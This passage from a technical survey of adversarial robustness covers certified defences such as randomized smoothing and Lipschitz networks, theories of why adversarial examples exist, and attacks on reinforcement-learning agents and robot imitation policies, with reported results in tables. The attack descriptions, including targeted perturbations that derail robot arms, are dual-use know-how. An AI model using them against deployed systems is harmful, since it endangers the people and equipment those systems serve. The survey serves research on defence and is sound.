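The guarantee holds for any image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks when no patch is present. If an attacker then adds a patch, the mask that hides it gives the correct label, and adding a second mask doesn't change that label. The defence rejects a wrong minority label because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. Checking 36 masks and their 630 pairs takes 666 passes through the network.

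On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reaches 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). It did much worse on traffic signs, where *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports certified accuracies of only 1.7% and 4.8% for two networks. They scored so low because ordinary training had not prepared them for signs with large parts hidden. Training on masked signs raised their certified accuracies to 53.5% and 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

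The original defence still classified about 73% to 75% of signs correctly under an actual patch attack, so low certified accuracy doesn't mean that attacks usually succeed. But that attack targeted the undefended network, and one that targeted the defence might have caused more errors.

### Small radii, narrow guarantees and cost

Certified radii are small compared with the budgets used to test adversarial training. RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 under L∞ allows changes with an L2 length of up to about 6.1 on a 224 by 224 image, twice the largest radius in the ImageNet table. Cohen and colleagues argue that σ and the radius can grow with resolution, because larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise.

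A certificate also covers only the kind of change it was computed for. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* describes a CIFAR-10 network with 57.2% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 72/255, or 0.28. Its accuracy was 21.0% under an L∞ attack at 8/255, which doesn't contradict the certificate because that attack can make changes six times as large in L2 distance. Randomized smoothing can certify robustness in other norms by using other kinds of noise. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), smoothing with uniform noise certifies 59.4% of CIFAR-10 images at an L1 radius of 1.0. None of these certificates covers a rotated sign or a change of lighting, and patch certificates don't hold if the patch is larger than the defender assumed.

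The main practical objection to smoothing is that it is slow. Cohen's group took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. An operator can certify a test set in advance and then use fewer noisy copies of each image to make predictions. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network, and reports certification almost ten times faster.

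Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, object that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. They build networks with a known Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. If the limit is 1 and the top logit leads by 0.5, no perturbation with an L2 length below 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, can change the label. This certificate is deterministic and takes one forward pass. LipNeXt keeps the limit at 1, whereas AlexNet's is almost 800,000, largely by using layers that preserve distances. With two billion weights, it certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1.0, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network and 64% for the best smoothing result in the table.

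## Why adversarial examples exist

The linear explanation treats adversarial examples as a side effect of how designers build networks, and boundary tilting treats them as a form of overfitting. On either view, a network that had learned its task properly would not be vulnerable to them. Later explanations attribute them to the training images, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, a shortage of training examples, or how networks store what they learn.

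### Useful patterns that an attacker can reverse

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label. A network trained only for accuracy will use them. The paper defines a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker pushes it as low as the budget allows. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. Suppose a faint texture averages 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.8. Attacked cats then average −0.3, which is closer to the dog average.

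To test whether such features matter, they built a training set in which almost nothing else could help:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, pick a target class t, either at random or by a fixed rule that always gives a wrong class.
3. Alter the image slightly with a targeted attack, so that the network labels it t.
4. Store the altered image with the label t.
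5. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on clean images with their correct labels.

To a person, nearly all the labels in the new set look wrong. The table gives accuracy on clean test images for CIFAR-10 and for a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
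| Altered, target from fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. If the rule labels every dog "frog", a network that learns what dogs look like will call clean dogs frogs and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations, and the same patterns must occur in real frogs.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features instead. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until both produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Normal training on the adjusted images gave a network with good accuracy on clean images and some robustness. The robustness almost disappeared when they used a normally trained network to make the images. Changing the training images can therefore make a network more robust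 without changing the training method.

This account also explains transfer, since separate networks trained on similar data will learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas's group trained five architectures on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also, when trained normally, fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This fits the theory's prediction, though five architectures are a small sample.

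### The 2019 discussion

The online journal Distill invited comments on the paper and published six of them with replies. The dispute was about what the results meant. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that no attempt to replicate the experiments failed, and that two of the people who replicated them had started out sceptical.

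A targeted attack might also add faint traces of visible features, which the new network could learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 images using only ten provably robust features. With random targets it scored 23.5% on clean images, so visible features may explain a good part of the 63.3%. With the fixed rule it scored 6.81%, below random guessing. Ilyas's group replied that this possibility was a main reason for including the fixed rule, under which the visible features point to the wrong class.

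*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the perturbations weren't needed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, had it relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the test set. In another experiment, an MNIST network assigned digits to pictures of clothes, and a new network trained on those labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that training on them is a form of distillation.

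The strongest challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. His attack pushes one network towards the target class while keeping ten similar networks on the correct class. At an L∞ budget of 8/255 it fooled the first network on 98.6% of images, but the examples transferred to a newly trained network in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for PGD. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both attacks and measured how often the new network chose the correct class of a clean image, and how often it chose the class that the rule assigns:

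| Attack used to alter the images | Correct class | Class from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A new network trained on Nakkiran's adversarial examples learns nothing useful about clean images, so some adversarial examples are just faults in one network. His result is also evidence against the distillation explanation, because the labels match the first network's output under both his attack and PGD, yet the new network learns something useful only from the PGD images.

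He also built a dataset with no non-robust features, made of black images and white images with slight pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. A classifier that checks overall brightness would withstand huge perturbations. A ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. It was still robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised those labels.

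In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that faults can also cause adversarial examples, but claimed that removing the faults won't be enough, because some adversarial examples exploit features that help with clean images. They also argued that networks trained on the fixed-rule images prefer non-robust features to visible ones. Nakkiran's PGD figures agree with this under L2 but not under L∞, where the new network followed the visible features more often.

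*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. It tests them on networks that learn in other ways, such as from unlabelled images, and finds them much less useful there than robust features. They may therefore be shortcuts suited to learning from labels rather than general properties of the objects.

### Errors in high-dimensional space

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses a task with no hidden patterns. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to classify points by sphere. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet PGD found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points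 on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They proved that errors must be close by if there are any appreciable number of them. In n dimensions, if a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomised smoothing. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling the distance would require cutting the error rate to about 1 in 600,000. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Even if all the errors are packed around one pole, a region with 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator, where most points are.

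A simpler network shows how such rare errors arise. It computes a weighted sum of squares, α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀², and assigns a point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. It classifies every point correctly only if every α lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, more than half of the coefficients were outside this range. A random point usually has only a small component in each of the 500 directions, so the errors in the coefficients average out. But if one coefficient is 1.2, an attacker can move a point on the inner sphere in that direction until the sum exceeds 1 and the network misclassifies it. With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect solution.

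The spheres are a poor model of photographs, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge. For MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the images. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was only 1.3. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow far more robustness than ordinary training achieves. Even for the spheres, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect robust classifier that needs only a modest amount of data.

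Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit that applies to every classifier. Let images fill a cube with pixel values from 0 to 1, and take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image of that class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

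U is the ratio of the class's highest density to the density of images spread evenly over the cube. If the class itself is spread evenly, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is 99.97% for any number of pixels.

The guarantee depends on U, which is enormous for real photographs because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Suppose a class of CIFAR-10 images filled only half the range of each of the 3,072 values. U would then be 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, while the usual budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of only 1.74. If images lie on a thin surface within the cube, U is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply directly. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding slight noise to thicken the surface, but the density may still be too high for a useful bound. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, since the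 answer depends on the data, the attacker and the norm.

Their comparison of datasets suggests that the variety of the images affects how easily a network is fooled more than the number of pixels does. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as CIFAR-10 images, but CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

If images lie on a thin surface, many directions lead off it, and training data contain little information about those directions. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) develops this into an explanation similar to boundary tilting. This explanation can't cover every case, because Gilmer's attack kept its points on the spheres and still found errors.

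A network can be vulnerable to adversarial examples without having learned anything. Bubeck's group proved this for two-layer networks with random weights, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves it for various convolutional networks with random weights. Such networks have learned no features from data, robust or otherwise, though their outputs are also useless for classification.

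### Too few examples

Another possibility is that robust classifiers exist but take more data to learn. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the amounts of data needed for clean and robust accuracy in a simple model with two classes, whose points are normally distributed around θ and −θ. One labelled example is enough for good clean accuracy if the parameters are suitable. Resisting L∞ attacks takes on the order of √d examples in d dimensions, according to the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023).

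The gap comes from noise in the learned weights. Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise on each entry has a standard deviation of 5. If a single example serves as the weight vector, the 10,000 small signals in a new point add up to about 10,000, while the noise largely cancels to about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 41,000, mostly from noise, so the score falls by more than 20,000 and the attack nearly always works. If the weights are instead the average of 25 examples, their noise shrinks to a fifth and the sum falls to about 11,700. The attack then lowers the score by only about 5,800, and the classifier still classifies the point correctly.

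Unlabelled and synthetic images improve adversarial training, which fits this explanation. But the explanation is about how much data a robust method needs. It doesn't imply that ordinary training would become robust with the same data, because nothing in ordinary training favours a robust solution over an equally accurate fragile one.

### A trade-off with accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes data on which no amount of training can make a classifier both robust and accurate. The label y is 1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time. Many weak features, say 10,000, are each normally distributed with a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1.

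A single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. The average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, which reduces that classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that relies on the strong feature alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

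No way of combining the weak features avoids the problem, because the attack makes those of one class look exactly like those of the other. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean error δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ in this example, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can't exceed 19% robust accuracy.

The proof relies on classes that overlap once the attacker has perturbed the inputs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether real datasets have this overlap. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes differ by about 0.21 in L∞, nearly seven times the usual budget of 8/255. A function that labels every point by the nearest class would therefore be accurate and robust on those images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from training methods that don't find such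 functions or don't generalise well.

The measured distance between classes probably overstates how far an image can change before its class becomes unclear. The nearest existing photograph of another class may be far away even though a slight change would make the image ambiguous, as Bartoldson's group found at 8/255. A function that fits every training image may also do badly on new ones.

In practice, robust models are nearly always less accurate than ordinary ones. Only two of the robust models in Bunzel's comparison had higher clean accuracy than an ordinary model of similar design, by about 0.4 points each. These results don't settle whether the loss of accuracy is necessary. Ilyas's group describes data on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile one.

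### More features than dimensions

Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have units by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store many more features if most are rarely present. This overlap causes interference, so activating one feature also produces a small false reading of others. Suppose a feature's direction has a dot product of 0.1 with those of 50 other features. Activating one of the 50 at strength 0.1 adds a negligible 0.01 to the feature's reading, but an attacker who activates all 50 at that strength adds 0.5.

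In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they packed more features into each dimension. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) reproduced this with networks that compress 100 features into 20 units, and found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. They also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training made the networks store fewer features per dimension, while networks trained without it had about twice as much interference between features on average.

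Nobody can yet control superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly in ResNet-18. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. It reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones, which they take as a sign of less superposition. However, robust networks may be easier to reconstruct because they ignore faint detail in the image and so have less to represent, as the theory of non-robust features would also predict. A more specific result is that PGD examples activated an average of 351 features in the last stage, compared with 126 for clean images.

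Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the best attack on a small linear network. The perturbations PGD found matched it closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Transfer between separately trained networks depended on whether they arranged their features alike. The transfer rate was 5% when the input features were independent and 98% when strong correlations in the data made every network arrange its features in almost the same way.

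Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, the overlap between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89 when this layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Both figures cover only successful attacks, so attacks still worked with ten dimensions, where little interference remained in the layer. They therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

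Wang attributes part of the weakness to the output layer. Even without adversarial training, a ResNet-34 whose last layer computes distances stayed much more accurate under an attack with very small perturbations than one whose last layer computes the usual weighted sums.

### Effects on human viewers

Adversarial perturbations can also mislead people, which suggests that they contain more than the faults of particular networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made perturbations of up to 32 brightness steps that fooled several networks at once. They showed people the perturbed pictures for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. People made more errors on these pictures than on clean ones. Flipping the perturbation upside down before adding it removed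 most of the effect, so the loss of image quality alone can't explain the errors.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of one photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two steps. The effect was small, and a forced choice between two pictures is a much more sensitive test than asking people what a picture shows.

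These results suggest that people respond weakly to some of the patterns that networks rely on heavily. They don't measure people's worst-case robustness, because nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so the perturbations were generated using networks and then transferred to people.

### Which explanations can be true together

The explanations based on non-robust features and superposition are compatible, because the first concerns which patterns the data contain and the second concerns how a network stores them. Tsipras's weak features are also non-robust features, and in that setting a model must lose accuracy if it stops using them. Nakkiran's example with black and white images shows that overfitting can also create adversarial examples.

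If interference between features is the main cause of adversarial examples, giving a network more capacity to represent the same features should make it much harder to fool without reducing its accuracy, whereas the extra capacity should help little if the features themselves are the cause. Testing this requires a way to change the amount of superposition in a large network while keeping the data and clean accuracy fixed.

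If robust networks have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones because of a shortage of training examples, the gap should close as the training set grows. If the trade-off is necessary, some of the gap should remain. On CIFAR-10 the gap has narrowed but not closed, even with hundreds of millions of synthetic images. That result is becoming hard to interpret, because at a perturbation budget of 8/255 some of the remaining errors are on images that people also misread. A smaller budget or larger photographs would give a clearer answer.

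## Attacks on reinforcement learning agents and imitation-learned policies

A policy is a function that maps what a machine observes to what it does next. In reinforcement learning, the machine, called the agent, learns its policy by trial and error from a numerical reward. In imitation learning, it learns to copy recorded demonstrations. Gradient attacks on classifiers also work on policies, but an action differs from a label in several ways.

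Nobody tells a reinforcement learning agent which action is correct, and several may be equally good. A robot's actions are usually continuous, such as moving a gripper by 3 millimetres, so there is no class boundary to cross and a small error may do no harm. Each action also affects what the camera sees next. An arm that drifts left may see the table from an angle its training never covered, so one error can lead to more. The harm appears as lost reward or a failed task over a whole episode, which is one complete run of a game or task.

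### The preferred action as the label

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used the policy's preferred action in place of the missing label, which assumes that the agent already plays well. FGSM then works unchanged and makes that action less likely.

Huang and colleagues had to adjust their attack for agents trained as deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN estimates a Q-value for each action, the total future reward expected after taking it, and always picks the action with the highest value. That choice changes only in jumps, so its gradient is almost always zero. They therefore used a softmax to convert the Q-values to probabilities.

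"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" tested attacks on agents trained with DQN, TRPO and A3C to play the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In many cases, an L∞ budget of 0.001 cut the agent's total reward by at least half. DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a brightness step, so rounding removes it when the frame is stored as an ordinary 8-bit image. An attacker who could only alter the image file therefore could not use this perturbation.

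The attack did even more damage when it could concentrate the same total change on a few pixels. The agents' input was four frames of 84 by 84 grey pixels, or 28,224 values, so an average change of 0.001 per value is enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In Pong, the most effective such change added a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations computed on a separately trained agent also lowered the target's reward, but by less when the two agents had learned with different algorithms.

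### Choosing when to attack

Huang's attack alters every frame, but altering many of them makes little difference. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked a Pong agent trained with A3C, which learns both a policy and a value function, an estimate of future reward. The attack had little effect when they altered every tenth frame, about 125 per episode. It was much more effective when they altered only frames with a high estimated value, about 120 per episode, in which the agent was close to scoring.

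They also computed a perturbation on every tenth frame and reused it on the next nine. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame, so a perturbation can remain effective while the picture changes.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, decided when to attack by measuring the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions. In Pong the gap is small while the ball is far away and large just before it reaches the paddle. When the gap exceeded a threshold, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack to make the agent choose the action it had least preferred. Across five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of the frames lowered the reward as much as attacking all of them.

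### Attacks that plan ahead

An action that looks harmless may lead towards a trap, so causing the worst action at every step does not always cause the worst outcome. Lin and colleagues therefore designed a second attack that lures the agent to a chosen state. A video prediction model forecasts the frame that would follow a sequence of actions. The attack samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 whose forecasts are closest to the target, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats the selection. It then makes the agent take the first action of the best sequence and plans again from the new frame.

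In three of the five games, this attack reached targets up to about 40 steps away in more than 70% of trials. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where random enemies made the forecasts less accurate. The targets were states that random actions had reached, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could lead an agent to an arbitrary state.

An attacker can also be trained with reinforcement learning to minimize the agent's reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training such an attacker and training the agent. When the observations are images, however, the attacker has to choose a value for every pixel at every step, which makes learning impractical.

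In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), Sun, Zheng and colleagues split the attack into two steps. A learned "director" decides how the agent's action probabilities should change, which takes at most 18 numbers in Atari games, and a gradient attack then finds pixel changes that produce that shift. They report that the method beat earlier attacks on both Atari games and simulated robots.

### Training agents to keep their actions steady

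Kos and Song retrained their agent on FGSM examples, after which it resisted FGSM even at larger budgets, but they did not test it against stronger attacks. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested stronger attacks on agents trained on attacked observations and found that this training gave little protection. It could also stop an agent from learning at all. A simulated hopping robot scored 3,168 after ordinary training but only 6 when every training step was under attack. A likely reason is that an agent learns from the situations it reaches, and under constant attack it may never get far enough to learn from success.

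Their alternative starts from a theorem. Let D be the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities with and without a perturbation, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. Then, for a constant α,

loss of expected reward ≤ α · (largest D that any permitted perturbation can cause)

Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty, the state-adversarial regulariser, to the training loss. It grows with the largest change in the policy's output that a perturbation within the budget can cause. Like the second term of TRADES, it can be computed without a correct label.

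The theorem motivates the penalty but is too loose to guarantee much. Reinforcement learning commonly discounts each step's reward by 1% relative to the one before. At that discount, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward for one step, while the expected total can't fall by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if D stays below about 1%.

The table gives average rewards without an attack and under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255. The last column gives the share of actions certified at that budget.

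| Game | Ordinary DQN | Trained on attacked frames | With the regulariser | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 → −21.0 | 10.1 → −21.0 | 21.0 → 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34.0 → 0.0 | 25.4 → 0.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 → 56 | 1,126 → 9 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 98.4% |

Zhang and colleagues also wrote new attacks for the simulated robots, which receive joint measurements instead of images. One maximises the change in the action, which is what the regulariser penalises, so the defence was tested against an adaptive attack. Another learns its own value function to find harmful actions. Combining the two cut the hopping robot's reward from 3,168 to 734 when it was trained without the regulariser, and from 3,704 to 1,224 when it was trained with it. The rewards under attack may still be too high, since the learned attacker of 2021, according to Sun and colleagues,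 did much better than earlier attacks in such simulations.

### Certificates for a whole episode

In Pong and Freeway the certificates covered every action, so no attack within the budget could have changed those games. In BankHeist they covered 98.4% of actions, which is a much weaker guarantee than it seems, because a single changed action can lead the game to frames that nobody has certified. The certificates for the original frames are then irrelevant. Statistical certificates, such as those from randomised smoothing, can also be wrong, and if each has a 0.1% chance of error, a thousand of them may well include a false one.

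Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, compute both a certified radius for each action and a lower bound on the total reward. For the radius they average the Q-values over noisy copies of the observation. Suppose Q-values range from 0 to 10 and the best two actions average 6 and 5. With noise of standard deviation σ, the radius is

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − Φ⁻¹(0.5)) ≈ 0.13σ

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomised smoothing. A classifier that gives its top class 99% of the noisy copies gets 2.33σ. The radius is small here because the best two actions are almost equally good, which is also when a wrong choice costs least.

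Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the reward without requiring every action to stay the same. Their agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation. The attacker has one L2 budget B for the whole episode, can spend it on any frames, and can react to everything that has happened so far. The usual smoothing proof does not cover such an attacker, because later perturbations may depend on earlier noise. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reacting gains the attacker nothing over spending the whole budget on the first frame. If the agent reaches a given reward with probability p when nobody attacks it, then under attack

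probability of reaching it ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

An agent that wins 95% of its noisy games will therefore still win at least 74% if B equals σ and at least 36% if B is twice σ.

In a one-point version of Pong and in Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, the smoothed agent's guaranteed reward was higher than the reward an undefended agent earned under attack. The theorem covers every adaptive attack within the budget. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed agent, it earned much more than the guaranteed reward, and they could not tell whether the guarantee was loose or the attack was weak.

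They also found that the certificates do not scale to longer games. One point of Pong takes about 100 frames of 7,056 pixels. Changing every pixel by 1/255, the budget in Zhang's experiments, produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 3.3 over the whole point. An agent that wins 95% of its games under noise would need a σ of 2, twice the range from black to white, to guarantee winning half of them against that attack.

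### One perturbation against five ways of imitating

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a network on pairs of observations and demonstrated actions. The attacker therefore has a label again. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, computed one universal perturbation per policy by raising the policy's own training loss on the demonstrations. The five algorithms they attacked have different losses:

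- Vanilla behaviour cloning outputs an action directly. The attack increases its squared distance from the demonstrated action.
- LSTM-GMM remembers earlier observations and outputs a probability distribution with several peaks. The attack lowers the probability of the demonstrated action.
- Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) gives each possible action an "energy" and searches for the lowest. The attack raises the energy of the demonstrated action relative to the others.
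- Diffusion Policy turns random noise into a sequence of actions step by step. The attack increases the error in its estimate of the noise.
- VQ-BeT picks from a learned list of short movements and adds a correction. The attack increases the errors in both.

The policies controlled a simulated robot arm using two cameras. The tasks were to lift a cube, put a can in a bin and fit a square nut over a rod. With white-box access and an L∞ budget of 16/256, the task success rates changed as follows:

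| Algorithm | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| IBC | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion Policy | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BeT | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

IBC was the hardest to attack on Lift, but it could hardly do the other two tasks even without an attack, so the evidence for its robustness comes from one easy task that tolerates imprecise movements. Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT also sometimes succeeded on Lift under attack, though their results varied widely between runs. On the two harder tasks, no algorithm that could do the task withstood the attack.

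Transfer also depended on the task. On Lift, perturbations made for one Diffusion Policy network left another with a 97% success rate, so the white-box attack had mostly exploited details of a single network. On Can, such perturbations reduced another Diffusion Policy network to 0% and vanilla behaviour cloning to 1%, whereas random noise of the same maximum size left vanilla behaviour cloning at 72%. On Square, perturbations made for the other four algorithms were less effective against Diffusion Policy, leaving it at 87% to 93%.

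Kalra and colleagues report that transferred attacks reduced task success on Lift by up to 88%. The largest reduction was for LSTM-GMM, whose success rate fell from 95% to 11%, but random noise alone lowered it to 41%.

### Attacking a denoising chain

Diffusion Policy is the hardest of the five to attack with a new perturbation for every frame. Its denoiser, the network that removes the noise, runs many times in a row and takes the camera image as input each time. The obvious attack, which maximises the distance between the final actions and good ones, has to backpropagate through all of these denoising steps, and the random starting noise changes the result each time the policy is run.

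Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, replaced this with a loss that needs only one denoising step. They take a good action sequence a, add noise of a randomly chosen level k, and show the denoiser the altered image:

maximise E ‖denoiser(a + noise, k, image + δ) − noise‖² over δ

If the denoiser mispredicts the noise at each step, the policy produces bad actions. In the targeted version, *a* is the action sequence the attacker wants, and the attack minimises the prediction error instead of maximising it, so the denoiser treats that sequence as correct.

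On the Lift task, a targeted attack through the full chain took about 67 seconds and left task success at 52%. Shortening the chain to eight steps cut the time to 5.8 seconds and task success to 24%, while the attack using the one-step loss took 1.3 seconds and left success at 2%. Even 1.3 seconds could be too slow against a real arm, which wouldn't pause during the attack as a simulator does.

A precomputed perturbation avoids the delay. Chen and colleagues compared both kinds at a budget of 0.03, or about 8 brightness steps. PushT, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a marked area, has a score from 0 to 1, and the other columns give task success rates:

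| Perturbation | PushT | Can | Lift | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Random noise | 0.66 | 88% | 100% | 82% |
| Precomputed, untargeted | 0.39 | 10% | 80% | 4% |
| Precomputed, targeted | 0.46 | 8% | 94% | 0% |
| New for each frame, untargeted | 0.19 | 2% | 62% | 0% |
| New for each frame, targeted | 0.10 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The per-frame attacks targeted a movement at the upper end of every action dimension, so these results show that the attack can push the arm off course, but not that it can steer the arm precisely.

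Chen and colleagues also placed printed-style patches on the simulated table, covering about 5% of the image, but these were less reliable. One patch lowered a network's success rate on Can from 98% to 16%, while a patch of random noise lowered it only to 90%. A network trained for Lift, however, still succeeded every time. On the hardest task, hanging up a tool, a patch lowered one network's success rate from 86% to 2%, but a random patch also lowered it to 12%.

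### Steering with a set of patches

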